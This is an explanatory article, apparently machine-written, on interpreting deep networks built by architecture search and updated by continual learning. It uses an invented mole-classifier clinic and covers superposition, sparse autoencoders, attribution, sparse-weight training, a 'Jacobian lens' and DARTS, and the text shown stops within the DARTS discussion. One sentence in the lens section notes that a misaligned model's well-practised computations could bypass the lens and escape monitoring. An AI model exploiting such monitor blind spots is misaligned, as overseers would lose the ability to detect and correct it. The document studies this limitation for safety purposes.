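# Interpretability of deep networks produced by automated machine learning and continual learning

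## How networks are built by search and updated after training

A deep neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a diagnosis, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Interpretability researchers study how these networks arrive at their outputs and try to explain it in terms people can follow. Two common practices make this harder. In automated machine learning (AutoML), software chooses parts of the design by searching over alternatives and keeping whatever scores best, so there may be no engineer who can say why the network has the structure it does. In continual learning, developers train a network on new data or tasks in sequence while trying to preserve what it learned before. These updates can make an explanation written a month earlier inaccurate.

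In an invented example that combines both practices, a skin clinic uses an image classifier to sort photographs of moles into "refer to a specialist" and "no referral needed". The clinic's supplier chose the network's design with a search program, which tried 400 designs and returned the one with the highest accuracy on photographs held back from training. At the end of each month, the supplier trains the network further on the photographs that doctors labelled that month. Privacy rules require the supplier to delete most older photographs, so it keeps only a small reference set. In published research, *One-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Network Similarity Directed Initialization* (2025) applies this kind of search to pathology images, and *HERCULES* (2026) combines architecture search with continual learning.

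### Weights, activations and training

A layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. This is written h = σ(Wx + b), where x is the layer's input, W and b hold the weights, and σ is the non-linear function, which might replace every negative number with zero. The results, h, are the layer's activations, which become the next layer's input. The network uses the same weights for every photograph, so only the activations change from one to the next.

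Training sets the weights. The software computes outputs for a batch of labelled photographs, and a loss function measures how far those outputs are from the labels. Backpropagation then calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and an optimiser moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This repeats many thousands of times. Training lowers the total loss on the training photographs, which Moosbauer (2023), in *Towards explainable automated machine learning*, stresses is only a proxy for the error on new ones. A network can fit its training set very well and still do badly on a new patient, so builders test it on data not used in training.

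Hyperparameters are settings that must be chosen before training starts. In *Automated Deep Learning*, Dong, Kedziora and colleagues (2021) separate the hyperparameters of the architecture (how many layers, of what type, connected how) from those of the training algorithm (such as the learning rate, which scales the size of each weight update). Moosbauer writes training as θ = I(D, λ), where a learning algorithm I takes a dataset D and hyperparameters λ and returns weights θ.

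Anyone with access to the clinic's file can read all of those weights, but reading them reveals little about what the network responds to. This is partly because of superposition, in which a layer represents more features (patterns in the input) than it has dimensions.

### The AutoML loop

Choosing λ by hand means training a network, looking at its error, changing a setting and training again. AutoML automates that cycle. Its goal, in Moosbauer's notation, is the λ that minimises c(λ), the error estimated on held-out data. Nobody has a formula for c, so the only sure way to find its value for a given λ is to train a network with those settings and test it. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) sets out the loop in four steps:

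1. The proposer reads the history of configurations tried so far, with their scores.
2. It picks the next configuration.
3. The system trains a model with that configuration and measures its score on validation data.
4. The system adds the new pair to the history, and the loop starts again.

In that work the proposer is a language model. More conventional systems draw configurations at random, mutate the best ones so far, or use Bayesian optimisation. A Bayesian optimiser fits a fast statistical model to the past results, uses it to predict the error of untried configurations and the uncertainty of each prediction, and picks a configuration that looks either promising or informative. Because training takes most of the compute, some systems also limit how much of it each candidate gets. The widely used Hyperband method trains many candidates briefly, keeps the better ones, trains those for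 longer, and repeats the process.

*Winning by Peeking* (2026) gives pseudocode for a complete system. The program first scores a fixed pool of standard models, then proposes new candidates until the time budget runs out, keeping the best so far. A later version of the code ends by combining the best three models of different types into a voting ensemble, which it returns if the ensemble beats the best single model. A user may therefore receive three models instead of one, and would have to understand how they vote as well as how each one works. The paper's title refers to a further hazard, selection on the test set. If the photographs used to choose the winner are also used to measure its reported accuracy, that accuracy will tend to be too high.

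A search program can treat almost any decision as a hyperparameter, including the type of model and the steps that clean the data. Some hyperparameters then exist only when another has a certain value. The list of every configuration tried, which Moosbauer calls the archive, is important for interpretability because it is the main evidence for working out why one configuration beat the others.

### Searching for an architecture

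Neural architecture search (NAS) is the part of AutoML that searches for a network's structure. *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), a survey, divides every method into a search space, a search strategy and a way of estimating performance. Most later work has kept this scheme.

The search space is the set of architectures that the method can represent. Some spaces describe a network layer by layer, with choices such as the number and size of filters in each layer. Others describe only a small block of layers, usually called a cell, and build the network by stacking copies of it. People define the search space, so the resulting network still depends on a good deal of human judgement, even though no one chose its exact architecture. If the clinic's supplier allowed only stacked cells, the repetition in the finished network comes from the supplier's decision.

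The search strategy determines which architectures to try. The options are largely those already described, plus reinforcement learning and gradient-based methods. Reinforcement learning trains a second program to propose architectures and rewards it for their accuracy. Gradient-based methods such as DARTS replace the choice between options, such as two kinds of filter, with an adjustable mixture of both, then tune the mixture with the same sort of small steps used to train weights.

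Performance estimation predicts how well a candidate network would perform without training it fully. Training every candidate to the end is simpler, but the computation required limits how many candidates a search can cover. Builders therefore train for fewer passes over the data, use a smaller dataset, or extrapolate from the first part of the learning curve. In a one-shot method, a single large network contains all the candidates as sub-networks that share weights, so one training run serves them all. A later survey with the same main title, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), notes that this inherently couples search and estimation, so the three-part scheme fits these methods less neatly, even though they require the least computation.

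*HERCULES* formulates the standard problem as finding the architecture in the search space with the highest accuracy on a given dataset. That objective does not favour networks that people can follow. If the clinic's search found two equally accurate designs, it would not favour one that was much easier to analyse unless the supplier had added a second objective.

### How a model changes after its first training

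The search usually ends when the network goes into use, but updates to the network continue. The simplest update is full retraining, in which the supplier discards the weights and trains again from the beginning on all the old and new photographs. Clinics and companies often cannot do this because it costs too much or the old data are gone.

In the classical form of continual learning, a network trains on tasks in sequence. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem as learning each task k with little or no access to the data of earlier tasks, while keeping the summed expected loss over all tasks up to k low. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of performance on earlier tasks when a network trains on later ones. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) distinguishes three versions by what the network has to work out when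 someone uses it, and the clinic could meet any of them. In the domain-incremental version, the inputs change but the possible answers stay the same, as when a new camera changes the look of the photographs. In the class-incremental version, the network must tell new categories from old ones, as it would if the clinic added a third answer, "urgent referral". In the task-incremental version, the network is told which task it faces, as it would be if the clinic also had it grade rashes and a nurse always chose "mole" or "rash" before uploading. Avoiding forgetting is fairly easy in this last version, as *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) observes, so a method's success there may show little about how it would perform in the other two.

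Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller or more specific dataset. Developers of large language models fine-tune in several rounds, first on example answers and then on preferences or rewards, and keep revising the model after release. Hou and colleagues treat this whole process as a continual-learning problem because each round can weaken what the model learned in earlier ones.

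Adapters are small sets of added weights. The best-known kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes a weight matrix and learns a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 16,000 trainable numbers, compared with one million in the original matrix. If the adapter is kept in a separate file, the developer can remove it and recover the original model exactly, which ordinary fine-tuning does not allow.

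Dong and colleagues note that the deployed network is usually identical to the trained one, but that developers compress it for phones and other constrained devices. Quantisation does this by storing the weights at lower precision, for example in 8 bits each instead of 32. Rounding the weights slightly changes the activations, which may change the classification of a mole close to the decision boundary.

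A system can learn after training without changing the network's weights by storing memory outside them. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), a frozen language model handles tasks governed by about 700 policy documents. After each episode, the system distils the feedback into short written lessons, stores them, and retrieves those that seem relevant to a later task. With the stronger of two models, the stored lessons raised the success rate on a single attempt from 0.248 to 0.397. The comparison system could already search all the policy documents, so the improvement came from the lessons.

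Sources disagree on whether this last kind of change is continual learning. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that continual updates to a model's weights are not strictly necessary. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for language-model agents, gives a formula that covers both views: (θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ). Here θ is the weights, s is whatever the system retains outside them, e is new experience and U is the update rule. An update may change θ, s or both. In the benchmark's own experiments, θ is fixed, so all learning has to happen in s.

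| Change | What it alters | Continual learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | All weights, starting afresh | No: old and new data are both at hand, and the old weights go |
| Tasks in sequence | Existing weights | Yes, the classical case |
| Fine-tuning | Existing weights | Yes, if keeping earlier abilities is an aim |
| Adapters | A small set of added weights | Yes, on the same condition |
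| Quantisation | Precision of the weights | No: the model learns nothing new |
| Outside memory | Stored text, skills or rules | Only in the wider sense |

The reason for excluding full retraining comes from *Online Fast Adaptation and Knowledge Accumulation* (2020), which distinguishes continual learning from ordinary training by its data, which arrive in sequence and cannot all be stored. For changes made while a model is in use, Hou and colleagues propose testing whether they persist. Sampling ten answers and taking the most common one improves a single reply but does not affect later ones. Test-time training stores what it learns from incoming data in the system, sometimes in the weights, and can affect later replies.

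The classical sense of continual learning is more useful for studying a network's internals, because only a change to the weights alters how the network computes. *Learning on the Job* lists as an advantage of outside memory that it avoids the new round of evaluation and safety work needed after each weight update. But a system whose success rate has risen by more than half is behaving differently even if its weights are unchanged, so a frozen model still needs further checking.

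### Interpretability, explanations and the four levels

It helps to distinguish interpretability from explanation, though many authors use the terms interchangeably and Moosbauer reports that the field has no agreed definition of either. Interpretability is how well a person can understand the way a system turns inputs into outputs. An explanation answers one question about that system, often a "why" question. Moosbauer judges an explanation by whether a person can understand it and by how accurately it describes the system, and these two aims usually conflict.

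One way to get an interpretable result is to use a model that is readable by design, such as a short decision tree or a linear formula, whose parameters a person can inspect. The other is to explain an opaque model afterwards, for example by varying one input and plotting how the average prediction responds. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for readable models, on the grounds that later explanations are often unfaithful to what the model computes. Readable models may be only slightly less accurate. Moosbauer cites a comparison by Freitas, who ran the AutoML system Auto-WEKA repeatedly and compared the best readable model with the best opaque one; the readable model often lost less than 1% in accuracy. But Auto-WEKA chooses among conventional learning algorithms, so the result gives little reason to expect a readable substitute for a deep network that classifies photographs. For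 the clinic, explaining the model afterwards is probably the only option.

What there is to explain goes beyond the network. Moosbauer distinguished three objects, nested inside one another: the model, the learning algorithm that produced it, and the AutoML system that configured the algorithm. Lindauer, Karl and colleagues (2024), in *A Call to Action for a Human-Centered AutoML Paradigm*, expanded these into four levels. Applied to the clinic, they give the following questions:

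1. The final model: why did the network refer this patient, and which patterns in a photograph generally lead to a referral?
2. The learning algorithm: has this month's training converged, and what caused the jump in the learning curve halfway through?
3. The AutoML system's choices for one task: why did the search return this architecture for mole photographs, and how much did the learning rate matter?
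4. The AutoML system's performance across tasks: why does this search program beat its rivals on many datasets, and which of its own components make the difference?

Moosbauer groups the effects of hyperparameters with the learning algorithm, while Lindauer and colleagues group them with the AutoML system's choices for a task, so a chart of which settings mattered can appear under either heading in the literature. Lindauer and colleagues' list of existing interpretability work in AutoML includes methods for the final model, for the choices on one task and for performance across tasks, but none for the learning algorithm.

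Different people need explanations at different levels. A doctor mostly wants to understand the final model. The supplier's engineers also want to know why the search returned it, and researchers who build search programs compare performance over many datasets. Lindauer and colleagues cite a user study in which participants chose to develop models by hand for higher-stakes projects because AutoML tools were hard to interpret. They cite another in which people who knew little about machine learning overestimated how well they understood the model that an AutoML system proposed. The second finding should worry the clinic more, because its doctors also know little about machine learning.

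The clinic's monthly updates affect these levels unequally. Each update produces a new training run and new weights, so questions about the learning algorithm and the final model come up again every month. The search ran only once, and its archive records how 400 designs performed on the photographs available at the time. After a year of new patients and perhaps a new camera, the archive still explains why the supplier chose this architecture, but it cannot show that the same architecture would perform best today.

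## Why a trained deep network is hard to interpret

The usual explanation of why a network's weights reveal so little about what it responds to rests on four premises:

1. The network spreads each computation over many weights and neurons. (A neuron is one entry in a layer's list of activations.)
2. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.
3. A layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so some features must overlap.
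4. Training rewards low error and gives no credit for readability.

If all four are true, a person who studies the network one part at a time will learn little about what the whole does. The evidence for them is uneven. Researchers have documented mixed neurons in large trained networks, but they have directly shown that features outnumber dimensions only in small artificial networks.

### Distributed computation and mixed neurons

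One way to test the first premise is to search for the smallest circuit in a network that can do a single task, meaning the smallest set of neurons and connections that still does it well when the rest are removed. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small language models of Python code and 20 simple tasks, such as predicting whether a string ends with a single or a double quotation mark. They also trained models to keep most weights at zero. Circuits in ordinary models were about 16 times as large as those in sparse models of similar overall accuracy, so an ordinary network uses many more connections for these tasks than a network of similar ability needs. The tasks are very simple, and the ratio could be different for something like judging a mole.

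Work by Dreyer and colleagues on ResNet50, an image classifier, illustrates the second premise. According to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), which cites this work, one neuron near the output was highly active for lipstick and for wild boars, and another for clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If the clinic's network had a neuron that responded both to ragged mole borders and to body hair, a doctor who saw that it was active would not know which of the two had activated it.

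Other neurons respond mainly to one kind of thing. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point to neurons in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves, but add that such neurons seem rare in large language models. Some of the evidence that neurons in language models mix unrelated things is weaker than it looks. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) took the 30% of neurons in GPT-2 that were most active for each class in a dataset. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews with two classes, the two sets overlapped by more than 60%. Two random sets of that size would overlap by about 30%, so chance doesn't explain the result. But film reviews share a lot of vocabulary, and a neuron that responds to writing about films would be in both sets without mixing unrelated things.

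Mixed neurons also do not prove the third premise, because they can arise in other ways. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features that each have their own neuron. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions stay at right angles, and rotating them back fully recovers both features. The survey also describes work by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights left several features on one neuron even though the layer had room to separate them.

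### Superposition and allocated capacity

Most work on superposition assumes that a layer's activations are a sum of feature directions, h = Σᵢ fᵢφᵢ, where φᵢ is the direction for feature i and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present in the input. A layer with m neurons has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold far more if they are allowed to overlap slightly, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m. These overlaps cause interference, where a reading of one feature also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is present.

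Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Features that are rarely present seldom occur together, so the interference between them seldom does harm.

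Allocated capacity measures how much of a dimension a feature has to itself. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, introduced it under that name, and Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, write it as:

C_i = (φ_i·φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i·φ_j)²

The sum in the denominator runs over every feature in the layer, including feature i. If φᵢ is at right angles to all the others, only its product with itself is left and the capacity is 1. Overlap with other features makes the denominator larger and the capacity smaller. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the capacities in a layer add up to at most the layer's number of dimensions.

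Suppose a two-neuron layer in the clinic's network stores three features, "asymmetrical", "ragged border" and "several colours", as vectors of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart. Each vector's dot product with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is cos 120° = −½. Each feature's capacity is therefore 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3, and the three add up to 2, the number of dimensions.

A later layer can read these features by taking the product of the activations with each direction and replacing negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU. If a mole is asymmetrical but has neither of the other features, the products are 1, −½ and −½, and ReLU turns them into the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If it is asymmetrical and has a ragged border, both features come out at half strength. If all three features are equally present, the vectors cancel and the activations are zero, just as they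 are for a mole with none of the features. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can tell these two cases apart in this arrangement. Training would probably avoid this arrangement for signs that often occur together, because the resulting errors would raise the loss.

Training divides capacity among features according to how much each helps lower the loss. In a small model that Scherlis and colleagues solved exactly, the most important features each get a whole dimension, less important ones share dimensions, and the least important get none. Features share only when their kurtosis, a measure of how much their variation comes from rare large values, is above 3. Below that, each feature gets a full dimension or none.

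Superposition can also make a feature hard to detect. Researchers often look for a property with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Shi and colleagues analyze two independent features stored in one dimension, pointing in opposite directions. The best linear probe explains only half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are, while the share explained by a ReLU decoder approaches 100% as they become rarer. A low score from a linear probe is therefore poor evidence that the network does not represent the property.

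Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what to generalise from their toy models to real networks. The researcher chooses the features in a toy model, but nobody has a list of a trained network's features to compare with its number of dimensions. Some features may not be single directions. Shi and colleagues cite evidence from language models of quantities that vary along curves and concepts that span several dimensions. For the clinic's network, the third premise is a plausible hypothesis that no one has checked.

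### Training and the meaning of a weight

The fourth premise is right about ordinary training, where the loss depends on the network's outputs and not on how the network produces them. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix M and applying M⁻¹ to the weights that follow may change every number in the embeddings, but the outputs and the loss stay the same. The loss therefore doesn't favour whichever version a person would find easier to read.

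Other layers apply a non-linear function to each neuron separately, so this kind of substitution would change the outputs. Elhage and colleagues argue that this makes features more likely to align with individual neurons, which may be why the curve detectors exist. Readable parts can therefore appear as a side effect of the architecture.

The substitution also helps explain why a network can be fully open to inspection and still hard to interpret. Anyone with the file can read every weight and follow every multiplication. An engineer can reproduce any output exactly and change any weight to see what happens, and the methods in the rest of this section all depend on that access. But interpretability requires understanding how the network gets from photograph to referral. Two files can contain different numbers and compute the same function, and a weight usually has no meaning that a person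 could read from its value.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined transformers (the usual architecture for language models) with most weights at zero. A substantial fraction of the remaining weights could be explained individually. This was not true of dense models, in which most weights are non-zero. The objection therefore applies to some extent to unusually sparse networks, but very little to the kind the clinic has.

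### What a sparse autoencoder recovers

If superposition is correct, neurons are the wrong units to study, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find better ones. It is a second network that takes the activations h of one layer, converts them into a much longer list z in which most entries are zero, and rebuilds the activations from that list. In its basic form:

z = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

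loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term of the loss is the error in the reconstructed activations ĥ. The second penalizes every active entry, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each column of W_d is a direction in activation space, and together the columns form the dictionary. To find out what an entry represents, researchers look for what the inputs that activate it most strongly have in common. One SAE for a single layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B language model has a dictionary of about a million entries, of which roughly a hundred are active at a time.

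This recovers a set of directions from which the activations can be rebuilt. It is a stronger claim that these directions are the network's own features, and a still stronger one that the network uses them. Shi and colleagues grade such claims by strength, and for the strongest they require an intervention that changes the feature and measures whether the output changes as predicted.

Different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so good reconstruction does not show which directions are the right ones. This makes it less surprising that SAEs trained from different random seeds can end up with different dictionaries, a problem that Shi and colleagues list among the method's documented failures. If the supplier trained two SAEs on the mole classifier, it could get two different lists of features for the same network.

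The way the entries divide up concepts causes two more faults. In feature splitting, several entries cover a single feature in the network. In feature absorption, a general entry stops responding whenever a more specific one is active. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a "math" entry that doesn't respond to text about algebra because an "algebra" entry has responded instead. The penalty on active entries encourages absorption, because if the "algebra" direction already includes the general mathematical part, the SAE can rebuild the activations with one active entry instead of two. Someone who used the "math" entry to find all the mathematical text would miss the text about algebra.

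Tian and colleagues measured how often entries in the Gemma SAE fail to activate on inputs that should activate them. For each entry, they gave a language model 15 texts that activated it, had the model write 10 similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the entry. Of 1,347 entries that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 (about 6%) responded to no more than half of the new texts, and 23 to no more than a fifth. Poor writing by the language model does not explain these failures, because people rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate an entry as indistinguishable from real examples, against 83% of those that succeeded. The 6% figure may understate the problem, since the team had already excluded nearly four-fifths of its sample, mainly entries that were rare or that failed on shortened versions of their own examples. The team acknowledges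 that this may favour simpler features. The average share of new texts that activate an entry also falls as dictionaries get larger.

A high score on several common measures is weak evidence that an SAE has found anything specific to the network. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting values scored close to fully trained SAEs on these measures. An SAE trained on a network with random weights is therefore a useful control. That network has learned nothing, so its SAE's score is a baseline that the trained network's SAE should beat.

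Despite these limitations, Shi and colleagues find that the features SAEs recover support detection and intervention in particular settings. The limitations do mean that a feature's label is better treated as a hypothesis to test than as a reading of what the network represents. Researchers also fit each SAE to one version of a network, so it may no longer match the network after the weights are updated.

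### What attribution shows and leaves out

Attribution methods score how much each input variable contributed to a single output. For the mole classifier, the scores usually form a heat map over the photograph. A simple version multiplies each pixel's value xᵢ by the gradient ∂y/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the referral score y would change if that pixel changed slightly. For a linear model with no constant term, these products add up exactly to the output.

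A deep network is not linear, so the gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose the referral score y rises with the amount of dark pigment x up to a ceiling, so that y = min(x, 1). For a mole with x = 2, a little more or less pigment makes no difference, so the gradient is zero and pigment gets an attribution of zero, even though removing all the pigment would lower the score from 1 to 0. Methods that compare the photograph with an altered version can avoid this error, but their attributions depend on the alteration the researcher chose.

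Even an accurate heat map may highlight the edge of a mole without showing whether the network relied on the edge's shape, its colour or a ruler beside the mole. It also doesn't show how the network computed the score from the pixels.

Attribution graphs fill in some of those steps. Their nodes are features from a learned dictionary, and their connections show how much each feature contributed to later ones for a particular input. Gao and colleagues note that the graphs Ameisen and colleagues built for production language models do not fully explain attention, the operation that determines which earlier words a transformer draws on. They also note that the connections meant to hold across all inputs are noisy, so researchers have to make a new graph for each prompt. An equivalent graph for the clinic could help explain why the network referred one patient, but it would not give a general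 rule for referrals. Any faults in the dictionary would also carry over to the graph.

### Training networks with sparse weights

The methods so far try to explain a network after ordinary training. Gao and colleagues changed the training instead. After each update, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 ended up non-zero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

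The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is active for any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step uses the first neuron to find where the quotation began and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

The researchers also described a circuit that counts nested brackets. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, so they predicted that a longer list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. When they tested long lists, the full model made those mistakes, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a plausible label on a neuron, because the explanation predicted errors that the researchers had not used to construct it.

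Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Circuits for harder tasks still contain polysemantic nodes. A researcher took about a day to interpret each of the three circuits they studied closely, which were chosen because they seemed simple. They do not expect the approach to produce frontier models. In preliminary work, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between the two sets of activations, so that the sparse model can help explain parts of the dense one. The clinic's classifier might be small enough for sparse training, but all of these experiments used models trained on Python code.

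### Reading words from a language model's activations

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduce the Jacobian lens, a method for large language models that have already gone through ordinary training. It translates the activations at an intermediate layer into a ranked list of words those activations tend to make the model produce, immediately or later in the text.

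To build the lens for layer ℓ, the team calculates how a small change in that layer's activations would alter the final layer's activations at the same position and at later ones. They average the result over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

Here t and t′ are positions in the text. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then applying the model's output step gives a score for every token (word or word fragment) in the model's vocabulary. The averaging is meant to separate a general tendency to produce a word from the effects of a particular prompt.

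In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones, though the model wrote neither. In another test, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the lens just before the answer, and when the researchers replaced the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

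They then split the representations of many concepts into a part made up of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically held only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping one concept's lens part for another's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped. Some of this difference is expected because the method selects directions by their effect on the model's words. The results of suppressing the lens directions are more informative. The model still wrote fluently but became worse at complex internal reasoning, a wider effect than the selection method alone would guarantee.

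The work has had outside attention, but the main results still come from Anthropic's experiments on its own models. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) wrote the commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* after several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers, and report that the paper changed partly in response to their questions. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* criticises the method as an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness and expresses doubt that the paper will ever go through peer review. The dispute about consciousness matters little for interpretability, which requires only that the lens reveal intermediate steps. The lack of peer review matters more, although others can examine lens readouts for open models.

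Gurnee and colleagues report that the lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and that it does not show how those concepts relate. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The part of the activations that the lens describes accounts for at most 10% of their variance. Well-practised computations can bypass this part, so the team does not claim that monitoring it would be enough to catch a misaligned model. Natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into free text, can express relations between concepts, but they take more compute and may produce descriptions that have no basis in the activations.

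The lens would not help the clinic much. Its detail comes from a language model's large vocabulary, but the mole classifier has only two possible outputs. The same calculation would yield one direction for "refer to a specialist" and one for "no referral needed", and neither would show which patterns in the photograph led to the classifier's output.

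## Why an architecture search returns the network it does

The clinic's supplier knows which of its 400 designs won the search and how accurate that design was, but not why it beat the other 399. A search is opaque when the winner and its score are recorded but the reason it won is not. The search would still be opaque if the doctors could follow every step the finished network takes from photograph to referral.

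An architecture search may return a particular network because a connection in its design makes it more accurate, or because the search ranks designs by something other than their accuracy after full training. Studies of differentiable search, which chooses an architecture by following gradients, have found evidence of both.

### How DARTS chooses a cell

*DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) introduced the best-known differentiable search. It designs a cell, which the builder stacks to make the network. In the version for images, each cell has seven nodes, each holding a set of activations. Two are inputs from the preceding two cells, four are intermediate nodes, and the last joins the intermediate results into an output. Each intermediate node can take input from every earlier node, giving 14 possible connections. The options for each connection are four kinds of convolution (small filters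 that slide over the image), two kinds of pooling (taking the maximum or average of neighbouring values), a skip connection that passes activations on unchanged, and "zero", meaning no connection. The search designs a normal cell and a reduction cell, which shrinks the image grid at two points in the network. Together they allow about 10¹⁸ architectures.

Nobody could test that many one at a time. DARTS instead trains a single large network, the supernet, that has every option on every connection. The output of a connection is a weighted mixture of what its operations produce:

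ō(x) = Σₒ wₒ · o(x), where wₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σₒ′ exp(αₒ′)

Here αₒ is a score for operation o. The formula for wₒ, called a softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. All scores start at zero, so every operation begins with an equal share. The search then runs as follows:

1. The program splits the training images into two halves, one for the network's ordinary weights and one for the scores.
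2. It changes the scores slightly to lower the loss on the second half. Ideally it would retrain the network fully for each new set of scores, but it approximates this with one training step.
3. It changes the ordinary weights slightly to lower the loss on the first half.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for 50 passes over the data.
5. On each connection it keeps only the operation with the highest score, ignoring "zero". Each intermediate node then keeps its two strongest connections and loses the others.
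6. It discards the trained weights, stacks the cell into a larger network and trains that from scratch.

Liu and colleagues ran the search four times from different random starts and kept the cell that did best after brief retraining.

*Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) calls the supernet a weight-sharing or one-shot model, because all the candidate architectures use the same weights until step 5. The DARTS search took 4 GPU days (one graphics processor running for four days), compared with 2,000 for an earlier search by reinforcement learning and 3,150 for one by evolution. But a convolution in the supernet learns its weights while other operations run beside it, and its input is also a mixture. A high score shows that the operation was useful under those conditions, which may differ from the conditions in the final network.

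DARTS scores operations rather than whole designs, so a run leaves no archive of designs and accuracies like the supplier's. Its record would be 224 scores, eight for each of the 14 connections in each of the two cells, and how they changed during the search.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the DARTS network had a test error of 2.76%, compared with 3.29% for the best of 24 randomly chosen cells, retrained in the same way. Liu and colleagues took random search's strong result as a sign that the search space matters a lot.

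### A near tie that the final network hides

Suppose one connection has three candidate operations, with scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 at the end of the search. Their exponentials are 2.72, 2.46 and 1.11, which add up to about 6.28. Dividing each exponential by this total gives the weight of each operation.

| Operation | Score | Weight in the supernet | Weight in the final network |
|---|---|---|---|
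| 5×5 convolution | 1.0 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 3×3 convolution | 0.9 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Skip connection | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0 |

If the connection survives step 5, the final network has a 5×5 convolution there and no sign of the alternatives, although they made up 57% of the mixture. Scores of 5.0, 0.9 and 0.1 would have given the 5×5 convolution a weight of 0.98 and produced the same final structure. An engineer who has only the finished network cannot tell which set of scores produced it. In the near tie, a slightly higher score for the 3×3 convolution would have reversed the choice, and a different random start might be enough to raise the score that much.

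Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the mixture and the final architecture may be a weakness of the method. Saving the scores would at least show which choices were close, but that helps only if the scores measure how useful the operations are.

### What the scores measure

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS*, tested whether an operation's score in the search reflects its effect on accuracy. They kept a single operation on a connection, trained the rest of the supernet until it converged again, and measured its accuracy. The operation with the highest score often wasn't the one that gave the highest accuracy. In a reduced search space with only two options, the scores favoured a skip connection over a convolution on 12 of the 14 connections, but the convolution gave better accuracy on half of them. Earlier researchers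 had seen DARTS return cells made up mostly of skip connections, and these cells performed badly.

Wang and colleagues explain this bias with a simplified cell. They argue that all the connections in a supernet cell estimate roughly the same ideal set of activations, m*. The input x to a connection is already an estimate of m*, because it comes from an earlier mixture. A convolution changes x and usually moves it further from m*. The scores that minimise the variance of the error then behave like this:

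- the convolution's score rises with Var(x − m*);
- the skip connection's score rises with Var(o(x) − m*), where o(x) is the convolution's output.

The skip connection gets the higher score because x is usually closer to m* than o(x) is. In experiments, the gap between the scores grew as the supernet became more accurate. A skip connection can therefore score highest because it changes the mixture least, which is a poor reason to select it for the network.

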